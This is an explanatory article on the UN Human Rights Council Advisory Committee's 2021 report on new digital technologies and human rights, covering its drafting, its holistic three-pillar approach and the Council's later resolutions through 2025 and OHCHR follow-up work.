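# The Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's 2021 report on new and emerging digital technologies (A/HRC/47/52)

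## Why did the Human Rights Council ask for this report, and who wrote it?

*Possible impacts, opportunities and challenges of new and emerging digital technologies* (A/HRC/47/52), dated 19 May 2021, is a 19-page report on how technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI) help and harm human rights, and on how the United Nations should respond. The Human Rights Council, the UN's main political body for human rights, asked its Advisory Committee for the report in 2019. The committee, a think tank of independent experts, argued for a "holistic" approach to technology, rights and governance.

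The UN has no agreed definition of "new and emerging digital technologies". In a passage quoted by the legal scholar Lorna McGregor, the Committee applied the term to innovations "that transform the boundaries between virtual, physical and biological spaces". Its examples included AI, the internet of things (everyday objects with a network connection), blockchain, cloud computing and techniques for turning people and their habits into data. This scope is very broad, as the states that wanted the report intended.

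### The UN bodies involved

The Human Rights Council consists of 47 elected states and meets in Geneva. It acts mainly by adopting resolutions, which are not legally binding, so they cannot force a state to change its laws or a company to withdraw a product. Within the UN, the Council can commission a study, hold a debate, give staff a task or create a new post. In resolution 26/20, for example, it created the post of Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities for three years, and it later renewed the post, according to UN agenda notes.

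The Advisory Committee has 18 members and meets twice a year. The Council established it in 2008 to provide research-based advice on request, according to Third World Network, an advocacy and research organisation. Members may propose topics, but the Council decides which studies it wants.

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) is the permanent staff. It organises the meetings, writes its own reports and carries out the tasks the Council sets.

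The UN's special procedures and treaty bodies were already working on digital technology while the Advisory Committee was drafting its report. Special procedures are independent experts, such as special rapporteurs, whom the Council appoints to report on a theme or a country. Treaty bodies are expert committees that monitor how states carry out the UN human rights treaties. Geneva Internet Platform's *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* lists an example of each from 2020: the special rapporteur on racism reported to the Council on discrimination in the design and use of emerging technologies, and the treaty body on racial discrimination published a recommendation on racial profiling by police.

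The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed on 16 June 2011, set out states' duty to protect human rights and companies' responsibility to respect them. They create no new legal obligations for companies. They come up often in this field because private companies build and run much of the technology.

### The complaint about "snapshots"

On 8 March 2019, during the Council's 40th session, Austria, Denmark, Singapore and the Republic of Korea made a joint statement. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text as *Joint Statement on New and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2019), with the number of other supporting states left blank. The four states acknowledged that earlier resolutions and expert reports had alerted the Council to some of the issues, but complained that its members still took "snapshots" of how particular technologies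 affect human rights, or dealt with one theme at a time. They wanted the Council to look at the whole range of effects together and to bring academics, civil society and the technology industry into the discussion. They also suggested that the Council could lose relevance if it failed to keep up.

This was a fair description of the UN's output. A background note for a later debate, the UN Human Rights Council's *Panel discussion on the impacts, opportunities and challenges of new and emerging* (2020), lists the topics that UN human rights bodies had taken up, including privacy, the gender digital divide, the safety of journalists online, online violence against women, hate speech, content moderation and the digital welfare state. But the four states gave no evidence that this division of labour did any harm, and no example of a problem that anyone had missed because of it. An automated benefits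 system could be one example. It affects privacy, equal treatment and social security all at once, so an expert whose mandate covers only one of these will see only part of the problem.

The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee had already offered to do a broad study more than a year earlier, in a research proposal attached to its *Report of the Advisory Committee on its 20th session* (2018). The proposal was titled "Digital transformation: the impact of new technologies on human rights". It is unclear whether the four states that pushed for the study got the idea from this proposal. Their statement also welcomed the work of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which the UN Secretary-General had set up in 2018.

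By June two more states had joined them. Geneva Academy's *Panel Discussion on Emerging Digital Technologies and Human Rights* (2019) is the programme of a two-hour event on 7 June. The Academy, an institute for human rights and humanitarian law, organised it with OHCHR and the Geneva missions of Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, the Republic of Korea and Singapore. These six states are the "core group" that has sponsored the Council's resolutions on the subject. One stated aim was to work out how to encourage "more comprehensive research" that would build on existing discussions of single themes. The Korean ambassador opened the event and a former chair of the Advisory Committee moderated. The speakers included Changrok Soh, a Korea University professor and serving member of the Committee, who later led the drafting of the report. So the sponsors, UN staff and the future lead author were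 discussing the project together a month before the Council formally requested the report.

### What the Council asked for in resolution 41/11

The core group presented its text at the Council's next session. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of internet rights groups, had flagged it in advance as a new resolution. The Council adopted it on 11 July 2019 without a vote, which means that no member insisted on one. In the preamble to resolution 41/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2019), the states recognised that the effects of rapid technological change on human rights "are not fully understood".

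Five operative paragraphs follow. In the first, the Council asked the Advisory Committee for a report with three components:

- an account of the possible impacts, opportunities and challenges of the technologies for human rights;
- a mapping of relevant initiatives that already existed within the UN;
- recommendations on how the Council, its special procedures and its subsidiary bodies could deal with the opportunities, challenges and gaps "in a holistic, inclusive and pragmatic manner".

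The report was due at the Council's 47th session, two years later. The Committee had to do the work "from within existing resources", meaning without extra money.

In the second paragraph, the Council told the Committee to consult states, regional organisations, OHCHR, special procedures, treaty bodies, other UN agencies, the High-level Panel, national human rights institutions, civil society, companies, engineers and academics. The third and fourth paragraphs concern a panel discussion that OHCHR was to organise at the 44th session, in mid-2020, where the Committee was to give an oral update on its progress. In the fifth, the Council uses its standard wording for keeping a subject on its agenda.

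The request shaped the report in two ways. First, it assigned every task to UN bodies, asking nothing of governments or companies, and sought recommendations about the Council's own system. Second, it already contained the word "holistic", which the four states had used in March and the Council repeated in July. The Committee made the word central to its 2021 answer. It had to work out what "holistic" should mean, but it did not introduce the holistic approach to the Council.

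### The questionnaire and the replies

The Committee set up a drafting group at its 23rd session, in the summer of 2019, and then sent out a questionnaire. Replies were due by 15 October, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee invites inputs on opportunities & challenges*. The Committee asked, among other things, whether the technologies create unprecedented challenges or have useful precedents, whether the existing human rights framework is adequate, what role the private sector should play, and how today's technologies differ from earlier ones.

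Respondents disagreed on that last question. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills thought that the speed, complexity and convergence of the technologies could bring a "step-change" in how people interact with them. In its submission, which it summarized in *Our take on the human rights challenges facing businesses deploying new tech*, the firm listed worries such as biased automated systems, mass surveillance, misinformation and the concentrated power of large technology companies. It recommended a holistic, interdisciplinary response, much as the core group had.

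In *Submission on New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, Bennett Moses, Joyce and colleagues (2019), legal scholars at UNSW Sydney, questioned the focus on new technologies. They argued that every era's technologies differ from the last era's, that "artificial intelligence" is often just a newer name for software or algorithms, and that many of the systems that governments use harmfully are technically simple. Their example was the Australian government's automated debt collection system, which divided a person's annual income into equal fortnightly amounts. This gave wrong results for people whose earnings varied over the year, and the government pursued them for debts they did not owe. The scholars advised the Committee to look at practices that affect human rights, whatever the age of the technology, and to avoid tying any new right or principle to particular technologies.

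This is a serious objection to the whole study, and the debt case supports it well, because a study of "new and emerging" technologies could easily miss a spreadsheet calculation that hurt a great many people. The Committee could not fully accept the objection, since the Council had put "new and emerging" in the title of the resolution.

The UNSW scholars also went further on companies than the Guiding Principles. They cited their colleague Monika Zalnieriute, who argued that the existing human rights framework is inadequate because it places obligations only on states, and that private actors should have legally binding duties too.

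A third view came up at a seminar in Seoul on 30 October 2019, which the published text of one talk labels an OHCHR event. Park (2019), in *technologies and human rights*, said that using software to solve problems raises no new human rights issues, and that biotechnology deserves closer scrutiny than information technology. Park wanted people to look first for remedies inside the technology. For instance, if an AI system reproduces human bias, its designers could use large datasets to detect the bias and add weights to counter it. Park and the UNSW group both played down the novelty of the issues, but the UNSW group wanted more law for private actors, while Park defended rules that shield online platforms from liability for what their users post.

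### Drafting through the pandemic

The drafting group had 11 members. Elizabeth Salmón of Peru was its Chair, and Soh was its Rapporteur, the member who leads the writing. The group brought a preliminary outline to the Committee's 24th session, in February 2020. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Informe del Comité Asesor sobre su 24º período de sesiones* (2020) describes the discussion on 18 February, at which two outside experts spoke: Amandeep Gill, who ran a project on digital health and AI at a Geneva research centre, and Ilcheong Yi of the UN's research institute for social development. States could also comment. India's delegate said, in the Permanent Mission in Geneva's *Statement by India at the 24th Session of the Human Rights Council* (2020), that technology itself is neutral but its design, deployment and the access to its benefits are not.

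The panel that the Council had ordered took place on 8 July 2020. The drafting group gave its update there, and APC reported that the study would cover technology, human rights and governance, so the three-part structure was in place ten months before the final text. Panellist María Paz Canales, of the Latin American group Derechos Digitales, called for human rights impact assessments that also cover economic, social and cultural rights. COVID-19 had by then given the subject some urgency. The European Union warned in a statement from its diplomatic service, EEAS's *Panel Discussion on New Digital Technologies* (2020), that tracking tools states had introduced against the virus could stay in place afterwards and be used for other purposes.

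The pandemic also upset the timetable. The Committee had planned to discuss a full draft at its 25th session, from 17 to 21 August 2020, and had to postpone that session to 15–19 February 2021. Soh's term as a member ran out in between, on 30 September 2020. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on its twenty-fifth session* (2021) is the main record of what happened next. On 17 February Soh returned as a guest panellist to present the draft. Representatives of the African Group, the core group, India, Panama, Russia, China and the European Union spoke, as did three non-governmental organisations. Two days later the Committee appointed Buhm-Suk Baek, also from the Republic of Korea, as Rapporteur in Soh's place. Salmón remained Chair. (One paragraph of the session report has her as Rapporteur, which looks like a slip, since it conflicts with the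 Committee's formal decision.)

At that meeting the Committee took note of the draft without adopting it, although it adopted another study, on women's representation in UN human rights bodies, subject to final editing. It told the drafting group to revise the technology study in light of the discussion and get all 18 members' approval electronically. The drafting group therefore made the final changes out of public view. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) had asked for changes on the day the session opened. ECNL's *Briefer on the UN Study "New and emerging digital technologies"* (2021) credited the draft with several strengths but criticised it for paying too little attention to inclusive dialogue and civil society participation.

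Soh led most of the work and Baek completed it. Both came from South Korea, which spoke for the core group. Committee members serve as independent experts, and nothing in the record suggests that the South Korean government dictated the text, but the sponsors were close to the process. In *Denmark and the core group on new and emerging digital technologies*, the Korean ambassador, Taeho Lee (2021), later thanked the members on behalf of the six states for drafting the report "in close consultation with the Member States, including the core group".

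The Committee submitted the report to the Council's 47th session, in the summer of 2021. The Council adopted its follow-up, resolution 47/23, on 13 July, before it had discussed the report with the Committee. They held that debate on 30 September, at the 48th session.

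## What does the report say and recommend?

The Advisory Committee concluded that new digital technologies have great potential to support people's rights and freedoms. It also found gaps in the human rights framework and proposed a three-part approach to fill them: a holistic understanding of technology, a holistic approach to human rights, and holistic governance. Ajai Malhotra, who chaired the Committee, presented these conclusions to the Council on 30 September 2021. UN Geneva's meeting summary, *Human Rights Council Holds an Interactive Dialogue with the Advisory Committee* (2021), and notes by the Geneva Centre, a human rights organisation, *Interactive dialogue with the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* (2021), both summarise his statement.

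### Opportunities and challenges

Malhotra spoke only briefly about the opportunities, but others gave examples. In its comments on the draft, ECNL said that people use the technologies to share ideas, which can advance rights and civic freedoms. Some speakers in the debate mentioned their use against COVID-19, and India's delegate described a new national scheme to give citizens a unique digital health ID.

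The Geneva Centre recorded seven challenges from the statement: excessive datafication, poor cybersecurity, false information, hate speech, the disempowerment of people without digital access, mass surveillance, and overreaching internet regulation. Its list ends with "etc.", which indicates that there were more.

All seven items on the list are problems rather than technologies. AI, which the Committee gives as an example in its definition of new and emerging digital technologies, can contribute to most of them. People can use it to write false news or pick out faces in a crowd. But an ordinary database can also be used for surveillance. To that extent, the list fits the UNSW Sydney scholars' advice to look at harmful practices.

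OpenGlobalRights, a human rights website, defines datafication as the process of turning phenomena into data, and traces its growth to a reliance on statistics combined with growing computing power. The Committee's definition of these technologies, as quoted by McGregor in *Researching the Human Rights Impact of New and Emerging Digital Technologies*, included "techniques for datafication", so the Committee was complaining about excessive datafication.

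India's health ID shows why it is hard to say in general how much is too much. A single number that links a patient's records can help a doctor in another city treat that patient, which serves the right to health. But it also makes it easier to assemble a patient's full medical history without their consent. If hospitals start requiring the ID, people who cannot register online may find it harder to get care. Cybersecurity is a third concern, since a leak would expose far more than one clinic's files. The scheme could therefore be an opportunity and also raise at least three of the challenges on the list.

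The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main UN human rights treaties, addresses many of these issues. Article 17 protects people against arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy, the right that datafication and mass surveillance most directly threaten. Poor cybersecurity also threatens privacy, even if the state or company holding the data did not intend to spy on anyone.

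Three of the other challenges concern speech, and addressing one can worsen another. Article 20 of the Covenant requires states to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Article 19 allows them to restrict expression only by law, and only where necessary for a few purposes, such as protecting public order or the rights of others. The Covenant has no general ban on false information. A government that blocks a social network to stop a false rumour may therefore address one problem on the Committee's list but create another, overreaching regulation. This is probably the best argument for studying the challenges together, since an expert who looked only at hate speech could recommend faster removal of posts without counting the lawful posts removed with them.

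### The gaps and the three-part answer

Malhotra told the Council that the existing human rights framework had "conceptual and operational gaps". In the ordinary sense of those words, a conceptual gap means it is unclear what a right requires or whom it binds. An operational gap means the rule is clear enough but nobody applies it, or the victim has nowhere to complain.

The Committee proposed the three pillars to close both kinds of gap. Their labels are abstract, so the example below applies them to a case. The example does not come from the Committee. It uses the method of the Australian debt collection system that the UNSW scholars had described, with invented figures.

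A seasonal worker earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, or $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. The worker claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The welfare agency's software divides the annual total from tax records by 26 and gets $1,000 for every fortnight, including those on benefit. The agency then demands repayment based on $13,000 of income that the worker did not earn in that period.

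**A holistic understanding of technology.** An engineer who tested only the program would find that it divides correctly. The faults are the assumption that people earn the same amount all year and the agency's decision to send out demands without checking it. An adequate review has to cover the code, the data, the rule, the staff procedures and the people who receive the demands.

**A holistic approach to human rights.** A privacy expert would ask whether the agency may use tax records in this way, and the answer could well be yes. But the worker has still lost money they had a claim to under the right to social security. The error also falls mainly on people with irregular work, which raises a question of equal treatment, and a worker without old payslips may have no effective way to challenge the debt. Considering all these rights together also shows a conflict between them. The agency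 could correct its sums by collecting every worker's pay data each fortnight, but that would mean more datafication.

**Holistic governance.** Parliament could require proof of actual earnings before the agency demands repayment. The agency could test the method before using it, and the company that supplied the software could warn of its limits. A court or ombudsman could cancel the false debts. Malhotra spoke of the "joint efforts of multiple stakeholders", and most failures of this kind need several bodies to act. But when four institutions share responsibility, each can wait for the other three, so somebody must have a clear duty to stop the demands for repayment.

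### Does "holistic" tell anyone what to do?

The Council had asked for recommendations addressed to its own system. ECNL confirms that the draft recommended ways to address the gaps and described existing UN initiatives. Neither summary of the September debate lists the recommendations by addressee. Malhotra presented the three-part approach to the Council.

He was more specific about the other studies he presented that morning. According to UN Geneva, the Committee wanted states to address the under-representation of women in UN human rights bodies by nominating and electing more women, making gender a specific criterion in selection and reporting regularly on progress. It also wanted a universal definition of terrorism in a legally binding instrument. When he discussed technology, he mentioned no new treaty and no particular step for any government. His short oral statement is weak evidence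 of how precise the 19-page report is, but states that relied on the statement would have had a way to think about the problem and few steps to carry out.

The word "holistic" does rule out some approaches, such as treating one body of law as sufficient. *Governance of Digital Technologies and Human Rights* (2022), an academic article in Global Challenges, argues that governance has to "go beyond data protection" and take a holistic approach to protecting human rights. One of its examples is the use of facial recognition to persecute dissidents. A government could store the images securely, under a valid law, and still use them to arrest everyone at a peaceful protest. But "holistic" doesn't help resolve a conflict between rights, such as the one over fortnightly pay data, because it adds considerations without ranking them.

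Some speakers in the debate were more specific. They called for a human rights-based approach, which starts from states' legal obligations and people's rights, and for human rights due diligence throughout a technology's lifecycle. Due diligence is a continuing process in which a company or agency looks for harm to human rights, prevents what it can and accounts for what it does. In the welfare example, the agency would compare the software's results with a sample of real payslips before launch, and afterwards track how many debts were overturned on appeal. An official can carry out these checks, and an outsider can find out whether they were done. The first check alone would probably have exposed the averaging error.

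### Other criticisms, and the debate in September

ECNL complained that the draft neglected civil society participation. The complaint matters in practice because people who receive wrong debt notices, and the groups that advise them, often notice a fault before the agency does. Malhotra's reference to multiple stakeholders is compatible with ECNL's request, but the phrase also covers companies and governments, and it is not evidence that the Committee changed the draft in response.

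Thirty speakers, 20 of them representing states or groups of states, discussed four studies on 30 September. The Geneva Centre's notes on the discussion are mostly about terrorism and racism. The only speaker they record criticising the technology report is the non-governmental organisation iuventum, which said the report could have covered more issues related to COVID-19. That criticism seems reasonable, since the Committee completed the study during the pandemic, when governments were hurriedly introducing digital tools. Malhotra's recorded closing remarks contain no reply to it. However, the Committee had already offered the Council a separate study called "Pandemics and human rights: lessons for the future".

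Much of the remaining discussion of technology concerned what the Committee should study next. The Council had given it no new mandate since 2020, and Malhotra reminded states that its members are unpaid, so their studies add nothing to the budget. One of its proposals was to study climate protection technologies. Russia objected that this would require specialised expertise, and Malhotra replied that the Committee could build on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's body for assessing climate science. Another idea was to study new technologies in the military field. Panama was interested, while Egypt wanted to limit the study to civilian uses. Both proposals would have returned the Committee to much narrower subjects after two years studying new digital technologies as a whole.

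## What did the Council carry into its later resolutions?

The Council has adopted three more resolutions on new and emerging digital technologies since the Advisory Committee finished its report: 47/23 in 2021, 53/29 in 2023 and 59/11 in 2025. The report is most clearly reflected in one paragraph of the preamble to 47/23, which the Council repeated word for word in 53/29. By 2023 the Council had turned its attention to AI and no longer mentioned the Committee.

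### What was new in 47/23

In resolution 47/23, adopted on 13 July 2021, the UN Human Rights Council repeated a phrase from resolution 41/11 about analysing technological change "in a holistic, inclusive and comprehensive manner". Because the phrase predates the report, its repetition is not evidence of the report's influence.

The new paragraph is in the preamble, which gives the reasons for a resolution, and not in the operative paragraphs, which contain its decisions and requests. In it, the Council highlighted a human rights-based approach that takes account of states' legal obligations, "a holistic understanding of technology", and "holistic governance and regulatory efforts". The last two phrases repeat the first and third pillars of the Committee's approach almost word for word, and resolution 41/11 contains nothing similar.

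In the middle pillar, the Council wrote "human rights-based" where the Committee had proposed a holistic approach. A welfare agency that checked its software against privacy law alone could claim to take a human rights-based approach, but not a holistic one. The Council recalled elsewhere in the preamble that all human rights are indivisible and interdependent, but this is standard UN wording that was already in resolution 41/11.

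The preamble to 47/23 covers disinformation, incitement to hatred, digital divides, unlawful surveillance, and internet shutdowns and censorship. These roughly match five of the seven challenges that Malhotra presented in September 2021, leaving out datafication and cybersecurity. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because UN bodies had worked on most of these problems before the Committee started, and the pandemic had made several of them urgent anyway.

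In resolution 47/23, the Council "welcomed" the Committee's work but only "took note" of its report. In UN usage, "takes note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, so it would be a mistake to cite the resolution as an endorsement of the report's contents. The Council may have chosen this wording because it had not yet discussed the report with the Committee.

The core group gave the report more credit. On 30 September 2021, Lee told the Council that the resolution's emphasis on the broad range of human rights effects, and on a holistic, inclusive and multi-stakeholder approach, was based on the Committee's recommendations. All of these points were already in the sponsors' 2019 texts, though the core group's account deserves weight because it drafted the resolution. Lee did not mention the three-part paragraph, which would have been a better example of the Committee's influence.

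### The vote

The Council had adopted resolution 41/11 without a vote, but it adopted 47/23 by 44 votes to none, with China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstaining. According to the Geneva Centre for Human Rights Advancement and Global Dialogue's *Action on Draft Resolutions* (2021), China called for the vote and had submitted three amendments, which it withdrew. The record gives no reason for either step.

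UN Geneva's *Rights Council Adopts Nine Texts* (2021) shows that the same three states, joined by Cameroon, abstained that afternoon on a resolution about human rights on the internet. China had called for that vote as well, although the Council had previously adopted the internet resolution by consensus. China also declined to join the consensus on a resolution about civil society. ECNL welcomed all three texts together in *Did the UN Human Rights Council strengthen protection of civic space* (2021), as resolutions that bear on civic freedoms online and offline. China's reservations therefore probably went wider than 47/23, and nothing connects them to the Committee's holistic approach. Russia, Cuba and India all voted in favour.

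Funding also changed. The Committee had written its report without extra funds, whereas the UN estimated the cost of carrying out resolution 47/23 at $404,700, more than three times the figure for the internet resolution. Most of the practical work now went to OHCHR.

### The turn to AI in 2023

AI is the main subject of resolution 53/29, which the Council adopted without a vote on 14 July 2023. The words "artificial intelligence" do not occur in the earlier resolutions 41/11 and 47/23.

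The longest operative paragraph concerns safeguards throughout the life cycle of an AI system, from its design to its use. The Council listed six matters that need particular attention:

- protecting people from harm, through safety measures, human rights impact assessments, human oversight and effective remedies;
- protecting people from discrimination, including by checking that training data are accurate and representative and auditing them for bias;
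- making AI systems transparent and decisions that rely on them adequately explainable;
- collecting, sharing and deleting data in line with human rights law;
- strengthening states' capacity to oversee AI and enforce the rules, "as necessary";
- promoting research on how to curb disinformation and hate speech while protecting free expression.

This is far more specific than anything in 47/23, and an official could turn the second item into a checklist. But the verbs are weak. The Council "highlights the importance of the need" to respect rights and, towards that end, "to pay particular attention" to the list, so each government can decide what that attention involves. Qualifiers such as "adequate" and "as necessary" give governments more leeway, and may help explain why a more detailed text than 47/23 passed without a vote.

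The Council also described the risks more firmly. In resolution 47/23 (2021) it referred to risks that the technologies "may have" for human rights, and in resolution 53/29 (2023) to risks that they "have". In 2023 it also expanded its list of rights at stake to include the right to life, the right to health, children's rights, and economic, social and cultural rights in general. In this respect 53/29 is closer than 47/23 to the Committee's middle pillar.

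Global Partners Digital's *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023) is the most detailed assessment of the changes. The organisation campaigns on digital rights and had tried to influence the text by sending the negotiators informal comments. It called the revisions positive overall and welcomed the life-cycle safeguards and the broader list of rights, but it regretted three omissions. The Council did not state explicitly that safeguards must be in place before anyone releases an AI system. It did not name migrants, refugees and stateless people, who often encounter AI at borders. It also did not recommend halting or banning AI systems whose uses are incompatible with human rights law, which OHCHR had recommended in a 2021 report on privacy.

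On the last point, the Council settled for stressing that "certain applications of artificial intelligence present an unacceptable risk to human rights", without identifying them. Any government can therefore say that its own system is not one of them. Global Partners Digital reads the resolution as giving examples, such as predicting behaviour and scoring individuals, but those uses appear earlier in the same paragraph, in a list of things that can entail "serious risks" without appropriate safeguards.

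Police can use the same facial recognition software to find a missing child or to identify everyone at a protest, and a ban on the tool would stop both. This is a reasonable argument for carefully describing the forbidden use instead of banning the tool, but it doesn't justify leaving that use unnamed.

The Council made its list of rights more complete, but its focus on AI also narrowed its view of technology somewhat. Few people would describe the income averaging in the Australian debt scheme as AI, and a department that wanted to avoid the six safeguards could argue that it isn't. The general paragraphs of 53/29 would still apply to the scheme, but the specific ones might not.

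Meanwhile the Committee dropped out of the text:

| | 41/11 (2019) | 47/23 (2021) | 53/29 (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption | No vote | 44–0, 3 abstentions | No vote |
| "Holistic, inclusive and comprehensive" analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three-part paragraph | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advisory Committee | Earlier work noted "with appreciation" | Work welcomed, report noted | No mention |
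| AI | No mention | No mention | Main subject |

In 2023 the Council took note "with appreciation" of two OHCHR reports it had requested in resolution 47/23. This was warmer wording than it had used for the Committee's report. It then asked OHCHR to map the UN's work on technology and rights, which it had asked the Committee to do in 2019.

According to Global Partners Digital, the Committee called for a systematic review of how the UN deals with technology and human rights, and the Council included that request in resolution 47/23. But in that resolution the Council asked for two expert consultations on narrower questions. The mapping it ordered in 2023 matches the Committee's recommendation much more closely. If the recommendation did have an effect, it took two years, and the Council did not credit the Committee.

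### Resolution 59/11 and its aftermath

The Council adopted resolution 59/11 on 7 July 2025, again without a vote, as the UN Human Rights Council catalogue record confirms. The UN Human Rights Council draft, dated 1 July, lists 40 sponsors. More than 60 states had sponsored it by adoption, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (2025), including Japan, Germany, Spain, Mexico and Chile, which the draft does not list.

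The new element in 2025 was an attempt to settle what the law requires. The main request, as summarised in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session after Adopting 25 Resolutions* (2025), was for OHCHR to clarify states' obligations and companies' responsibilities across the life cycle of the technologies, and to identify gaps. In the case of the wrongly calculated welfare debts, everyone can agree that the risk exists, so it is more useful to establish whether a government breaches its obligations by sending out the demands before anyone has checked them, and what the software supplier should have done.

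South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs emphasized consistency most. Several international bodies were developing norms for digital technology, and the sponsors wanted them to coordinate better. The Council therefore asked OHCHR to convene regular meetings of the relevant UN human rights bodies. The ministry was promoting its own resolution, but this request does address the 2019 complaint about "snapshots" more directly than any of the holistic wording. The experts on privacy, racism and social security would at least have to discuss their work with each other. However, none of them can overrule the others, so their recommendations could still conflict.

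The Committee's report probably mattered little by this stage. In its one-paragraph summary of the resolution, UN Geneva names OHCHR's mapping report as the starting point for the new study and does not mention the Committee. So short a summary is weak evidence about a five-page resolution, but it fits the pattern of 2023, when OHCHR's reports took over as the basis for further work.

The Council has adopted these general resolutions every two years, so the next would be due in 2027. In 2026 it dealt with AI under other headings. At its summer session it asked OHCHR for a study of emerging threats to freedom of expression, including those from AI, according to *62nd session of the Human Rights Council* by GANHRI, the global alliance of national human rights institutions. The question of limits came back in September, when Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported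 that High Commissioner Volker Türk had called for independent verification of AI and common safety limits. AI then became a focus of the autumn session, according to a statement from Bern republished in Ziegler's *The impact of AI on human rights* (2026).

### Did the Council stop taking snapshots?

Since the 2021 report, the Council has commissioned four more technology studies from the Advisory Committee, each on a single subject: climate protection technologies, neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity), military technology, and gender-based violence committed using technology, such as stalking someone through their phone. Climate and military technology had both come up as possible topics in the September 2021 debate.

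The Council asked the Advisory Committee for a comprehensive report and then for four narrower studies, which on the face of it is what the sponsors had complained about in 2019. It also adopted other narrow texts, including a 2022 resolution on cyberbullying. In April 2025 it adopted one on digital technology and human rights defenders, after 12 rounds of informal negotiation, according to ISHR's *States adopt substantive resolution on human rights defenders*. Even at the session that produced 59/11, it separately arranged a panel on how digital technologies could help to end female genital mutilation and adopted a resolution on protecting children in the digital space.

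In *Emerging Technologies and Human Rights at the United Nations*, Yilma (2023), a legal scholar at Addis Ababa University, described the Council's approach as fragmentary because its general resolutions increasingly overlapped with older ones on subjects such as privacy, and because it was also starting separate discussions about particular technologies. Each new discussion brings its own negotiations and reports, and a small diplomatic mission or a poorly funded civil society group cannot follow them all.

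A general resolution that also has to cover blockchain and cloud computing cannot examine neurotechnology in detail. Suppose a school gives its pupils headsets that measure their attention. Whether this violates their freedom of thought depends on what the headsets can detect, who sees the results and whether pupils can refuse. A study of neurotechnology can examine these questions.

The narrow resolutions also seem to take wording from the general ones. ECNL's *New and emerging technologies and human rights* quotes the cyberbullying resolution on safeguards for the "conception, design, use, development, further deployment and impact assessments" of digital technologies. Resolution 47/23 has the same list in the same order. Israel led the cyberbullying resolution and is not in the core group, so the wording had spread beyond the states that wrote it. The shared wording gives people working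 on cyberbullying and people working on AI the same stages to check, though it does not guarantee a shared method.

On balance, the narrow studies seem to complement the report's broad approach more than they return to a piecemeal one. Dividing up a subject does most of its damage when nobody combines the findings, and the Council was slow to give anyone that job. It asked for a map of the work in 2023 and for regular meetings only in 2025. Two UN studies that gave a government incompatible advice about the same system would be a convincing sign of failure.

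### Would a declaration work better?

Yilma had a more basic doubt about whether the resolutions, holistic or not, would matter much. They could gain influence through the treaty bodies, whose members could draw on them when reviewing a state's record or interpreting a treaty. States could also raise the subject when they review one another at the Council. But treaty body members work part-time, have limited resources and change frequently, so Yilma expected the resolutions' influence to be gradual at best and perhaps minimal. Yilma also found little new in them, since much of the content repeated standards that existed elsewhere, especially in Europe.

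As a remedy, Yilma proposed a declaration by the UN General Assembly, where all member states have a seat. A declaration is not a treaty either, but UN lawyers once advised that it is more solemn than an ordinary resolution, that it creates a strong expectation that states will comply, and that custom may in time make its contents binding. It could also set out rights and principles in full. Yilma thought this would be most useful in the Global South, where many governments had not yet written rules for these technologies and could use the declaration as a model.

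The article came out in March 2023, four months before 53/29, and its complaint about thin content applies less to that resolution than to the earlier ones. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/213 on human rights and digital technologies. It recognised the need to protect human rights throughout the life cycle of the technologies, which it listed as running from conception to "evaluation and regulation". It also used the same sentence as 53/29 on companies' responsibility for harm linked to their products, although both bodies could have taken this from the Guiding Principles. The General Assembly did part of what Yilma wanted by bringing the subject to a forum of all UN members, but it used an ordinary resolution, which lacks the added weight of a declaration.

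A declaration on all digital technologies would probably take much longer to negotiate than the 2025 text on human rights defenders, which took twelve rounds of talks and covers a single group of people. The states that resisted a list of banned uses in 2023 would also have a stronger reason to resist one in a declaration, because it might later become law. The declaration could therefore end up less specific than resolution 53/29, though more formal.

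Others have tried to turn the existing holistic approach into practical steps. Seoul National University's AI policy initiative and the Universal Rights Group, a Geneva think tank, published reports with this aim between 2022 and 2025. The think tank also held a two-day meeting with South Korea's mission in May 2023 on the role the Council and its experts should play in this field. Seven weeks later, a paragraph in the Council's resolution 53/29 encouraged states to discuss how the Council could work more effectively on the subject. South Korea was involved in both the meeting and the resolution, so the meeting may well have helped to prepare that paragraph.

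The discussion was still going on a year later. An outline for an informal meeting on 9 July 2024, published by Luxembourg's UN mission in Geneva (2024), describes plans for a discussion paper for the Council's President on human rights and AI. The diplomats in charge intended to ask what the Council was already doing about new technologies and what more it needed to do. The Council had asked the Advisory Committee much the same question five years earlier, in resolution 41/11.

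## What has the UN Human Rights Office been asked to do since, and what has it done?

OHCHR has produced all four reports that the Council requested in resolutions 47/23 and 53/29, and in June 2026 it published a study that matches the main request in 59/11. It has found it harder to expand its practical help to governments, because that takes staff and money, and by early 2026 it had lost a good deal of both. Few of the tasks have a documented link to the Advisory Committee's 2021 report:

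| Task | Resolution | Result by December 2026 | Link to the 2021 report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultation and report on technology companies | 47/23 | Report in 2022 | Documented: OHCHR had to consider the Committee's work |
| Consultation and report on technical standards | 47/23 | Report in 2023 | Documented, in the same way |
| Map of the UN's work and its gaps | 53/29 | Report in 2024 | Plausible |
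| More staff capacity, and advice to states that ask | 53/29 | Some advice, but large staff cuts | None documented |
| Further report on technology companies | 53/29 | Report in 2025 | Indirect, through the 2022 report |
| Study of states' obligations and companies' responsibilities | 59/11 | Matching study in 2026 | Indirect, through the map |
| Meeting with a range of interested groups, and a summary | 59/11 | Due by early 2027 | None documented |

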